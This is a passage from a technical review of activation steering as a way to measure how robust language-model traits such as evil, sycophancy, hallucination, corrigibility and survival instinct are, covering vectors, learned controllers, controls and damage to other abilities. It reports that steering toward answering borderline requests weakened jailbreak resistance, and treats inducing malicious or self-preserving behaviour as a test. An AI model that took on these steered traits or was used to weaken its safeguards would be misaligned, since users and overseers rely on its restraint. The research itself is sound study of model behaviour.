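To train the controller, they had each model answer the extraction questions under instructions to show a trait, and kept the answers that scored at least 50. The controller learned to make the otherwise unchanged model produce those answers. Its training set had 150 examples for each of seven traits, plus 200 general examples. The flow time varied at random during training, so the data didn't link any particular flow time to a particular score.

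The researchers used calibration to find the flow time for each requested trait score. On ten questions, they measured the mean trait score at 13 flow times from 0 to 3, fitted a curve that never decreases, and took the smallest flow time at which the curve reached the requested score. They then generated answers to ten other questions at that flow time. Each model received 28 requests, for scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on each of the seven traits.

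| Model | Requests within the fitted range | Mean error (points) | Within range and coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 6.2 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14 | 4.7 | 13 |

Gemma's average error is smaller, but it is calculated over fewer requests. Some individual errors were also much larger than the averages. On Qwen, requesting a hallucination level of 80 produced 61.3, and requesting an evil level of 40 produced 23.9.

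A target score can be unreachable because it is too high for the controller to reach or because the model already scores above it without steering. An evil score of 80 was too high in all three models. None of the four hallucination targets was reachable in Gemma, but the controller raised that score to 94.8, so the targets were almost certainly below Gemma's score without steering. Counting unreachable targets would therefore mix traits that resist steering with traits the model already shows.

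The comparison with fixed vectors matters most for robustness. The table shows Qwen's evil scores of 3.3 and 71.5 alongside other results at the same coherence floor of 75. It also includes fixed vectors chosen in two other ways. One is the principal component (the main axis along which paired activations differ), and the other is the direction that best separates the two groups.

| Model and trait | Mean difference | Principal component | Separating direction | Controller |
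|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, evil | 3.3 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, impolite | 1.4 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, apathetic | 24.7 | 7.4 | 33.3 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, impolite | 52.9 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, sycophantic | 89.9 | 11.2 | 72.4 | 87.2 |

The controller's large gains over the mean-difference vector came where that vector had almost no effect, and it did slightly worse than the vector on Qwen's sycophancy and Gemma's rudeness. The choice of method therefore changes which model appears most resistant. Llama is far more resistant to rudeness than Gemma under the mean-difference vector (1.4 against 52.9) but less resistant under the controller (72.3 against 51.4). Qwen is the most resistant of the three models to evil under the vector and the least resistant under the controller.

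The score of 3.3 therefore shows that one vector at one layer could not produce malice in coherent text, which is not evidence that Qwen resisted malice. In a separate test without the coherence floor, the mean-difference vector could reach nine of twelve targets for evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen. At most eight of those can belong to sycophancy and hallucination, so the vector must have raised evil to at least 20 at some dose, presumably in text that was no longer coherent. A badly aimed vector would behave this way, because most of its push disturbs the model without strengthening the trait.

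The figure of 71.5 has the opposite problem, because a controller trained on evil answers may add malice as well as reveal it. Qwen had written those answers under instruction, so it could already produce such text. But when Jin and colleagues trained the controller further, leaving Qwen and therefore its character unchanged, the evil score on held-out questions rose from 61.6 to 94.2, and the flow time needed to reach a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. A controller trained on a broad set of concepts, without the persona answers, reached only 8.9 for evil. A flexible enough network could presumably make any model write malicious text by changing its activations, and its success would then be weak evidence about the model.

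The study shows how far each method can raise a trait while the text stays coherent, but not whether the controller needed a shorter push than the vector, because flow time does not measure length.

### Different vectors with the same effect

In principle, many vectors steer equally well, according to Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A quantity is identifiable if the observations allow only one value for it. They argue that a steering vector is not identifiable (apart from its scale), even for a researcher who can read and alter the activations at a layer. For a small push, the model's output scores change by αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix holding the rate of change of every output score with respect to every coordinate of the activation. If J turns some direction v₀ into zero, then

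J(v + v₀) = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. Such directions make up the null space of J. Since v₀ can have any length, infinitely many vectors are equivalent to v. They all share the part of v that lies outside the null space.

The proof assumes that the model's computation is smooth enough to have a Jacobian almost everywhere, that prompts are varied enough for different levels of the trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that steering has some effect. It also requires the Jacobian to have a null space, which Venkatesh and Kurapath infer from earlier work on large networks. They estimated its size from how activations vary, but acknowledge that they did not verify that this matches the null space in the proof. The Jacobian also differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction in the null space for one prompt may be outside it for another. The set of vectors equivalent on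 every prompt could therefore be much smaller than the proof suggests.

Suppose v has no part in the null space, and v₀ lies entirely in it and is three times as long as v. The vectors v and v + v₀ produce the same behaviour at the same α, but the second push is √10, or about 3.2, times as long. A researcher who measures relative strength would call the trait 3.2 times as robust with the second vector.

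Venkatesh and Kurapath name three kinds of constraint that might single out one vector: that the directions for different traits vary independently, that the representation uses few components, or that the direction works across many kinds of prompt. They did not test whether any of these succeeds. Within the linear approximation, a simpler constraint is enough for measuring a dose, namely choosing the shortest of the equivalent vectors. There is exactly one, and it is what remains after removing the null-space part. Dose can be measured this way without settling what the vector represents.

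Their experiments support the general idea less firmly than they claim. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, with five traits that included politeness and truthfulness, and added a random perpendicular vector of length one to each steering vector. Trait scores changed by an average of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the 0.2 they had set as negligible. But the steering vector was a raw difference of means, and if it was much longer than one, the addition barely changed its direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so one would expect little change even without a null space. When they varied the kind of prompt, differences for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the original kind, which they attribute to noisy classifiers.

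They also compared the mean-difference vector with a principal component from the same prompts. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. The scores would also be this close if neither vector moved the trait much. If both vectors did work equally well per unit length, and the effect is linear, then for the pair at −0.54 a push along their sum would need less than half the length of a push along either one for the same effect. This is because adding the vectors cancels much of what they don't share and keeps the effect of both.

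*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that different vectors can have the same effect. It compares a sycophancy vector, built from about 2,000 labelled pairs of answers, with vectors from an existing library of general roles, which were made without any data about sycophancy. Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays a role, such as Skeptic or Judge, and when it acts as its ordinary assistant self. The test had 300 questions, based on a survey of philosophers, in which the user states an opinion and the model picks between two answers. The models were Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, which are larger than most in this literature.

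A vector built specifically for a trait is not necessarily the one that changes it with the smallest dose. On average, steering toward Skeptic, Devil's Advocate or Judge reduced the log-odds of the agreeing answer 68 per cent as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma and 98 per cent as much on Qwen, with pushes of equal length within each model. The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built vector, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. If a role vector and the purpose-built vector were exactly perpendicular and their effects were linear, combining them in the best proportion would match the purpose-built vector's effect with a push about 17 per cent shorter on Gemma and 29 per cent shorter on Qwen.

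The Gemma result is more convincing, although the percentage is lower. Random vectors of the same norm hardly changed Gemma's sycophancy, while the role vectors had effects 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, by widely varying amounts, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond their average. The purpose-built vector was no better separated from its own random controls. Some of the reduction on Qwen may therefore come from the size of the push rather than its direction.

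A vector's name also doesn't reliably predict its effect. Steering Gemma toward Peacekeeper, Pacifist or Collaborator barely raised sycophancy, so a researcher who tested the model's candour with these roles would have concluded that it was very robust. (Qwen was harder to test because it already agreed with the user 84 per cent of the time.) The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy on both models, but Gemma had to be steered toward the role and Qwen away from it.

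### Variation between inputs and datasets

Even a well-chosen vector works better on some inputs than on others. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of this variation in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made mean-difference vectors from 40 multiple-choice datasets on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Earlier work had mostly reported averages, but they calculated the slope of the response separately for each question. The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets steering moved the responses to nearly half of the questions in the opposite direction to the one intended.

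Averaging across questions can be badly misleading about robustness when steering makes the trait more likely on some questions and less likely on others. Suppose each unit of dose adds 2 to the log-odds of the trait on half the questions and subtracts 2 on the other half. The average log-odds stay the same, so the trait seems impossible to shift, even though steering has changed the log-odds on every question.

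Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues randomised which option showed the trait when they made the vectors, but the same vector still worked better when that option was, say, B instead of A. The favoured option differed between datasets. This effect is separate from a model's ordinary preference for an answer position because it concerns how far steering moves the answer, not where the answer starts. Balancing the order of the options therefore does not remove the effect, but reporting the slope for each order would reveal it.

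Datasets that were easy to steer on one model also tended to be easy on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Because the models differ in size, architecture and training data, Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. This makes it harder to rank the traits of a single model, since a trait may score as robust because its dataset produces a poor vector. They suggest that when steering fails to change a behaviour, the dataset might have too few or poor examples, or the behaviour might not correspond to a single direction, or it might be several behaviours under one name. The trait could also be robust, but it would have to be robust in both models. The correlation is less of a problem for comparing two models on the same dataset, because it measures only the order of the datasets and would be just as high if one model needed twice the dose for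 every dataset.

How well a vector works also depends on the prompt. When Tan and colleagues made a vector under a neutral prompt and used it with instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, it usually still worked, but less well on average. It tended to lose more of its effect when the unsteered model's behaviour differed more between the neutral prompt and the new one, although this correlation was weak. A system prompt that makes a model more candid could therefore raise the dose needed for flattery partly because a vector made without that prompt works less well with it.

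Later work has confirmed this unevenness and partly explained it. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested several ways of writing the extraction prompts. All of them produced vectors that worked on average, but 29 to 43 per cent of samples moved in the wrong direction, so rewriting the prompts alone is unlikely to fix the problem. Vectors worked better when the activation differences used to compute them pointed in the same direction, as the 2026 study of directional agreement also found.

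### Unstable choice of layer

The best layer for a vector can be as hard to find as the vector itself. LayerNavigator, an automated method, chooses which layers to steer by scoring each one on how well it separates the two groups of activations and how closely the individual pairs align with the overall vector. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) tested whether its choice of layers stays the same when the extraction prompts are reworded. They altered the prompts with synonyms, small character changes or substituted words, kept the meaning close to the original, and ran the method again.

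The abstract says the chosen layer shifted by at most 17 positions, but the results include average shifts of 20 for principal-component vectors on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer moved less for mean-difference vectors, with average shifts of 0.7 to 6.7 positions across the three traits and three models in the main results. Those shifts are still enough to matter, because Feng and colleagues' carelessness score fell a long way when the layer moved by five.

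Le and Le also found the true best layer by steering at every layer. For mean-difference vectors on Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator's choice was 1 or 2 layers from the best with the original prompts and 9 to 17 layers away with the altered ones. On the 30B model, it was 23 layers away for one trait even with the original prompts. The alterations came from a search for ones that made steering fail, so ordinary paraphrases would probably do less harm.

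Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the best layer was very consistent across datasets, and used layer 13 on Llama and layer 21 on Qwen for every dataset. The two findings are compatible. Tan and colleagues chose their layers by steering at each layer and measuring the result, whereas LayerNavigator predicts the best layer from activations alone. For a robustness test, a direct search is worth the extra computing time.

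### Reporting the smallest dose

A vector that works and a vector that fails carry very different information. If a push of a certain length changes the behaviour, the trait can withstand no more than that, at least for pushes of this kind. If a push of the same length along another vector does nothing, a better vector might still succeed. The sensible quantity to report is therefore the smallest threshold dose over several directions and layers:

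D = min over v and ℓ of α_τ(v, ℓ)·|v| / R_ℓ

where α_τ(v, ℓ) is the threshold coefficient for vector v at layer ℓ and R_ℓ is the typical length of the residual stream there. D is an upper bound on robustness. Trying more vectors can lower it and can never raise it.

The directions should include at least a mean difference, a separating direction, a few related role vectors, and combinations of those that work. If the model refuses to write trait-showing answers, the researcher may take a vector from a fine-tuned relative of the model. Every dose considered when finding the minimum must meet the coherence floor. Learned controllers are better reported separately, because they can supply the behaviour themselves and more training makes them stronger even when the model hasn't changed. The same objection applies to any vector optimised directly for trait-showing text, so the researcher should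 fix the list of methods before seeing the results.

The minimum of many noisy dose measurements is usually too low. Jin and colleagues largely avoid this problem by using half of the questions to select the vector and layer and the other half to measure the dose. The random controls need the same selection step. If a researcher tries ten directions at five layers, the fair comparison is with the best of fifty random attempts, not the average one.

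Comparing two models also requires running the same search for directions on both, because the model that gets more attempts will tend to look less robust. Even then the ranking is provisional. If D is 0.3 for one model and 0.2 for another, an untried direction may still change the first model's trait at 0.1.

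## How steering damages other abilities

A threshold dose is evidence about a trait only if the model still works at that dose. Steering also weakens abilities unrelated to the trait, and changing the firmest traits takes the strongest steering. A researcher therefore has to work out how much of a change in behaviour is due to this damage.

### Why a strong push breaks more than its target

A model's later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers normally produce, and strong steering moves the activation outside that range. Suppose steering adds a vector that is at right angles to the activation and r times as long. The sum is √(1 + r²) times as long as the original activation. Layer normalisation scales it back down, so everything the model had computed before steering shrinks to 1/√(1 + r²) of its usual size, which is 98 per cent when r is 0.2, 71 per cent when r is 1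 and 45 per cent when r is 2. The component along the steering vector also takes values that may never have occurred in training.

Steering vectors also overlap with directions that other abilities depend on. A mean-difference vector contains whatever differed between the two groups of answers, including tone or length, and steering amplifies all of it.

Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a trait in Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B made coherence fall earlier and more steeply than suppressing it, for all six personas they tried. This fits the first explanation, because amplifying a trait like evil moves the model toward text it rarely writes. They also suspect overlap, because the residual stream mixes information about knowledge, space, time and truth, and a vector added there may amplify noise unrelated to the persona. Their result can't separate the two causes, because stronger steering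 moves the activation both further out of range and further along every overlapping direction.

### Damage mistaken for a change of character, or for resistance

Damage from steering can mislead a researcher. A judge may score incoherent text as resistance to steering or as the trait itself, and a general loss of restraint may look like a change in one particular trait.

The sweeps in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) show most clearly the risk of mistaking incoherence for resistance. Bas and Novak steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, talking like a pirate, punctuation habits and impersonating Marie Curie. They added mean-difference vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question.

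Trait expression rose at small steering coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at large coefficients. Trait expression declined because the text had become too broken to show any trait, not because the model was robust to steering. A researcher who tested only a large coefficient might therefore mistake a low trait score for robustness. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) also reports a roughly single-peaked response, in a different task on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

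Averaged over all trials, Bas and Novak report a coherence of 49.3 under steering, compared with about 88 when they prompted a model to adopt the behaviour. Relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models they prompted. These averages presumably include coefficients nobody would choose in practice. In the sweep, personality traits peaked lower and broke down earlier than personas such as pirates, but in the comparison with prompting, the traits scored 90.8 under steering and the personas 67.1. The inverted U is more believable than any ranking of the 50 behaviours, since it appeared in all five categories.

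The opposite error, scoring incoherence as the trait, is a particular risk for hallucination because a damaged model also makes false statements. Bas and Novak found that steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting and took this as a sign that the tendency is easy to amplify, but damage could explain some of the increase. They also warn that the judge may favour exaggerated answers, which strong steering tends to produce.

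A loss of restraint is harder to spot because the text stays fluent. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters toward answering such requests, using five methods set up to preserve refusals of harmful ones. These are the results for a mean-difference vector on the Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

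| Test | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests, first set | 84% | 92% |
| Answers harmless requests, second set | 43% | 58% |
| Safety score on harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Safety score on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.27 |

Safety under jailbreaks, which are texts written to get around a model's safeguards, fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. Without the jailbreak tests, the steering would have seemed to change only over-refusal, apart from a small drop in safety.

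The same thing could happen in a test of character. If a researcher steers a model toward flattery and it begins to endorse a user's harmful plan, the steering may have weakened the model's caution while barely changing its candour. Researchers can check for this by running tests of restraint unrelated to flattery, including adversarial ones, at the same steering strength. If the model fails all of these at about the strength where flattery appears, the threshold measures restraint in general.

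### Benchmarks that miss the damage

Many steering studies check for damage with MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that subtracting a persona vector during generation lowered MMLU scores. They also tried adding the vector during training to keep the model from acquiring the trait. According to Anthropic's summary, this reduced MMLU accuracy little or not at all.

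One reader of the summary disputed the claim, estimating that a coefficient of 1.0 reduced evil expression from about 90 to about 50 but also reduced MMLU accuracy from about 58 to about 50 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so the model would have lost roughly a quarter of its accuracy above chance, while the trait fell by less than half. The reader did not say whether these figures came from steering during training or during generation. Anthropic itself reported that steering during generation damages other abilities, so figures from that method would not contradict the summary, but they would show that the damage can be substantial.

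Izawa and colleagues found that steering changed MMLU scores by less than half a per cent for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the model's text was incoherent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, did not track the loss of coherence in Qwen and tracked it only loosely in Llama. Scores on a test of instruction-following fell modestly, and at higher strengths than coherence did.

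This is probably because a multiple-choice answer needs only one token, whereas in a long answer each token becomes input for the next, so small errors can build up. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a trait score is sound. It is safer to measure coherence on the same answers that the judge scored for the trait.

### Steering within a damage budget

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, turned the problem around by fixing the acceptable damage in advance and asking how much behaviour could change within it. The study covers Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all in their instruction-tuned versions, and seven behaviours:

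- sycophancy
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility
- survival instinct (favouring the model's own continued operation)
- myopic reward (preferring immediate rewards)
- coordination with other AI systems

Each test question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. The score was the average probability that the model gave to that answer. For each behaviour, Raj computed a mean-difference vector, scanned every layer, and tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at nine neighbouring layers. Raj then chose the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions as the steering layer. Raj measured damage only after choosing the layer, using MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge for science questions and HellaSwag for common sense.

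A coefficient was acceptable at a budget of ε if

lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy ≥ −ε

held on all three benchmarks. Raj used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. From the acceptable coefficients, which always included zero, Raj took the one that changed the behaviour most and tested it on new questions. A result survived if the behaviour still moved the right way, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and if the new benchmark questions also met the budget. Nothing could be adjusted after this test began.

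Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases at each budget.

| Budget | Cases with a nonzero coefficient | Cases that survived | Survivors among nonzero cases | Survivors among all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Survival at 1 point was low because of the damage limit. Of the 24 nonzero cases, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 met the damage limit again. The behavioural effects were stable. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, the average gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two.

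Raj acknowledges that some of the failures at the 1-point budget may be due to chance. If steering changed 4 per cent of the 1,500 MMLU answers, improving as many as it worsened, the lower confidence bound would be about 1 point below zero. Harmless steering would then fail the 1-point budget about half the time on MMLU alone. The wider budgets leave more room for sampling error, which may explain part of the jump to 72.7 per cent.

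The budget also affects which model looks easiest to steer safely. With a budget of 1 point, 4 of Mistral's 5 nonzero cases survived and none of Llama 2's 3 did. With a budget of 3 points, Mistral had the lowest survival of the four models, with 8 of 14, and Qwen2.5 had the highest, with 12 of 14. The counts are small, but ranking models by how much steering they can take requires more than one budget.

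The settings that met the 3-point budget still damaged other abilities. Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and by more for longer pushes. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in writing, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 of these problems, and the confidence interval showed a clear loss in just 14 of the 56 cases. But the average loss was more than three times the budget, which did not cover GSM8K. This suggests that the three benchmarks it did cover failed to detect some of the damage.

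Steering controlled written answers less well than multiple-choice ones. Raj asked the models 24 open questions for each of three behaviours. A judge that was not told which answers came from steered models rated each answer from 0 to 4.

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

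Steering away from hallucination raised it as much as steering toward it, as one would expect if much of the change came from damage to the model's abilities. However, the judge's ratings were not checked against human ratings. A researcher who steered in only one direction would have seen hallucination rise and might have concluded that the model's honesty had weakened. Running the negative coefficient as well is an easy way to catch this mistake.

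Llama 3.1 also sometimes kept writing until it reached the 4,096-token limit. This happened on 7 of 24 questions when Raj steered it away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when Raj steered it toward hallucination. Raj excluded those questions before judging, so the table leaves out some of the worst damage.

Sycophancy steering carried over only partly to new subjects. Raj built vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, and its confidence interval excluded zero in 9. Vectors that worked on their own subject typically kept a little under half of their effect on the other.

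The study is a single-author preprint on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Raj wanted to find usable settings rather than to measure character. Its main contribution to measuring robustness is comparing traits at equal damage to the model's other abilities. If steering shifts sycophancy a long way but hardly changes corrigibility within the same limit on damage, corrigibility is the more robust trait relative to those abilities, provided the two steering vectors are equally good.

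### Controls for the size and disruption of a push

Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, drawing 20 control vectors of each kind.

If a learned steering vector has a larger effect than a random vector of the same norm, the norm alone doesn't explain the difference. Damage to the model could still explain it, because the random vector might disturb the model less than the learned one.

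A label-shuffled control uses the same pairs of answers and the same extraction procedure as the real vector, but scrambles which answer in each pair is labeled as showing the trait. The researcher swaps the two answers in each pair with a probability of one half, averages across the pairs, and rescales the result to the real vector's length.

An off-target-KL-matched control uses random vectors that disrupt the model about as much as the real vector does. Raj used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to measure how much the real vector changed the model's next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours. Raj then adjusted each random vector's strength to produce the same change, to within 10 per cent, and succeeded in about 95 per cent of attempts. If such a control doesn't change the target behaviour, general disruption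 of that size can't explain the real vector's effect on it.

| Vector | Average gain | Settings where the real vector beat the top of the control range |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.124 | – |
| Norm-matched random | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Off-target-KL-matched | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

The top of the range is the 97.5th percentile of the 20 control vectors, which is a rough estimate with so few draws. On average, the controls had no effect, so neither length nor general disruption explains the effects of the real vectors. In individual settings, the label-shuffled vectors were the hardest to exceed, probably because they still contain some of the trait. Randomly swapping labels rarely cancels the trait direction exactly, and rescaling then enlarges what is left, which points toward the trait in some draws and away from it in others.

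In a robustness test, each control needs to be tested across the full range of steering strengths, because a random vector's effect at one strength is a poor predictor of its effect at twice that strength. If random vectors start to raise the trait score at a strength of 4, that is reason to doubt a threshold of 5 for the real vector, but not a threshold of 2.

None of the three controls detects a general loss of restraint, so a vector that made the model reckless in every respect would easily pass all of them. To rule this out, the researcher has to measure other traits while steering with the same vector at the same strength.

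### Spillover between traits

Raj steered toward each behaviour at 20 per cent of the typical activation length and measured the other six. Averaged over pairs of behaviours, the probability of an untargeted behaviour changed by 0.006 to 0.016 at most depths, but by about 0.036 when steering was applied 42 per cent of the way through the model. Three of the four models had their best steering layers near that depth. The cosine between two vectors weakly predicted the direction of the spillover (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04), so the other traits still need to be measured directly.

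Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, tried to remove spillover, the effect that steering toward one value has on others. They steered answers about climate policy toward four values: accuracy, economics and technology, social justice, and duties to future generations. The mean-difference vectors for these values overlapped heavily, with cosines between 0.70 and 0.85, so steering toward one value also moved the activation along the other three directions.

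Their correction subtracts the overlap. If D is the matrix whose columns are the steering vectors, each of length one, then G = DᵀD contains the cosines between them. For a list w of requested amounts, they use the coefficients

α = G⁻¹w

so that the push has exactly the requested component along each direction. With two vectors at cosine 0.7 and a request for one unit of the first alone, the corrected push is 1.96 times the first vector minus 1.37 times the second. It has a component of 1 along the first and 0 along the second. It is also 1.4 times as long as the first vector, so if only the component along the first vector matters, the threshold dose in units of length rises by 40 per cent. Making a push more specific can therefore make a trait look more robust.

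To measure the effect of steering, a judge compared steered and unsteered answers and decided which put more emphasis on a given value. Choosing the steered answer 50 per cent of the time would mean no change. The net effect is the percentage for the target value minus the average for the other three values. On Llama-3.2-3B, the correction raised the net effect from 5.9 to 14.0 points.

| Steering | Target value | Other values | Net effect |
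|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 |
| Corrected | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 |

The other values scored 49.4 per cent before the correction, almost exactly what no spillover would give, although Pan and colleagues describe the spillover from ordinary steering as substantial. Most of the improvement came from pushing those values below their unsteered level. A user may want this for emphasis in an essay, but it would be another side effect in a test of character, since a researcher measuring candour wants the model's other traits to stay where they were. The behaviour changed even though the corrected vector has no component along the other directions, so here too a vector's geometry can fail to predict its effect on behaviour.

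### The usable range

The steering strength at which a model counts as broken depends on the minimum coherence researchers require, which varies widely. Jin and colleagues required an average coherence of 75, while other studies accept 50. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses the highest strength at which incoherence stays at or below 10 per cent. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* discards any setting in which the model completes less than 80 per cent of its tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) requires 90 per cent of the coherence of a normally behaving model.

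Once the minimum coherence is set, a binary search quickly finds the steering coefficient that matches it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a search that starts with the range 0 to 10 and tests the midpoint. If coherence is above the target, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Interpolating between the nearest coefficients on either side then gives the trait score at the target coherence. The method assumes that coherence falls steadily as the coefficient rises. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest limiting any search to coefficients below the point where the output collapses onto a few tokens or stops depending on the prompt.

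*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used a similar search, with another model judging coherence, to find the highest steering strength at which fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters stayed coherent. Its vectors represented the effect of fine-tuning, not character traits. Smaller models might become incoherent at lower strengths than larger ones, which would affect comparisons between models of different sizes.

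These ideas suggest comparing the dose that changes the trait with the dose that breaks the model. The usable-range ratio is

W = (dose at the coherence floor) / (threshold dose)

Pharmacologists use a similar ratio, the therapeutic index, to compare a drug's toxic dose with its effective one. When W is well above 1, steering can change the trait while the model still writes properly. When W is below 1, the model stops writing properly before the trait changes, so the researcher can learn nothing about its character from the threshold.

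An invented example shows how W can reverse a ranking.

| Model | Trait changes at | Model breaks at | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| B | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

B is more robust by raw dose, since its trait withstands a dose of 3.0 and A's only 2.0. But A is more robust by the ratio W, because its trait holds through 83 per cent of the range in which the model works, compared with only half for B. W also has no units. If a researcher doubles the length of the steering vector, both doses halve but W stays the same, which is an advantage when the two models have activations of different sizes.

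But W has its own confounds, which the simple theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues makes visible. The threshold dose is the trait's margin m divided by its sensitivity k, and cross-entropy rises by about ½α²V, where V is the average variance of the push's effect on the next word. If the model stays coherent until this rise reaches C, it breaks at a dose of √(2C/V), and

W = (k/m)·√(2C/V)

The quadratic rule holds only for small doses, so this shows what affects W but can't be used to calculate it. A firmer trait has a larger margin m, which lowers W as intended. But W also falls if the model is fragile (small C) or if the vector disturbs many words for each unit of change in the trait (small k relative to √V).

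If heavy compression lowered B's breaking point to 3.6 but left its threshold at 3.0, its W would drop to 1.2, the same as A's, with no change in its character. If the researcher instead used a vector at cosine 0.5 to the effective direction, the threshold would double to 6.0, the breaking point might hardly move, and W would fall to about 1. A fragile model or a poor vector can therefore produce a low W that looks like firm character.

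Model size could bias W in the same direction. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), steering made instruction-tuned models choose a different tool. The eight models with at least 4 billion parameters crossed the midpoint at coefficients between about 0.50 and 0.61, while most smaller ones needed stronger steering and the smallest, Gemma 3 270M, never changed its choice. If small models also break sooner, their higher threshold and lower breaking point would both lower W. A small model could then seem to have a firmer character than a large one because it is harder to steer without damage. However, choosing a tool is not a character trait, and small models may not break sooner.

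W also depends on the coherence floor. If A's coherence fell to 75 at a dose of 2.4 and to 50 at 3.2, lowering the floor from 75 to 50 would raise its W from 1.2 to 1.6. W may also depend on how many examples the researcher used to build the vector, because Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked at higher coefficients before quality collapsed. If the trait is hallucination and the coherence score penalises false statements, the same behaviour affects both parts of the ratio.

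It is therefore better to report the two doses separately, along with the dose at which norm-matched random vectors break the same model. If random vectors also break A at about 2.4, A is fragile and its low W is little evidence about its character. If random vectors break A only at 6.0, the damage comes from this particular vector, and a cleaner vector might give a much lower threshold.

### Gentler ways to steer

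If a steering method does less damage, researchers can steer harder before the model fails, so they can measure traits that would otherwise survive until that point. Each layer's attention step has many heads that process information in parallel, and Izawa and colleagues steered only a few of them. To choose the heads, they computed a persona vector for each one and scored it by how much it contributed to the persona vector of the whole step. In each of their two models, three heads in a single layer scored far higher than the rest, at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering only those heads produced the personas with much less loss of coherence than steering the residual stream.

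Herbster and colleagues instead tried steering only some tokens. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, much larger models than most in this literature, system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then used steering to try to restore honesty and compassion. One method added a fixed vector to every token's activation. The other two measured how far each activation already lay along the trait direction and changed it only if it fell short of a boundary that separates honest from dishonest answers. One of these moved the activation to a set target, and the other moved it to its mirror image across the boundary.

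All three methods largely restored the traits. On the Llama model, honesty reached about 62 to 77 out of 100, while coherence stayed at about 87 to 89. The fixed vector reduced general capabilities the most, while the mirror method preserved them best. In long conversations, the fixed vector also made the model repeat itself far more than the selective methods did.

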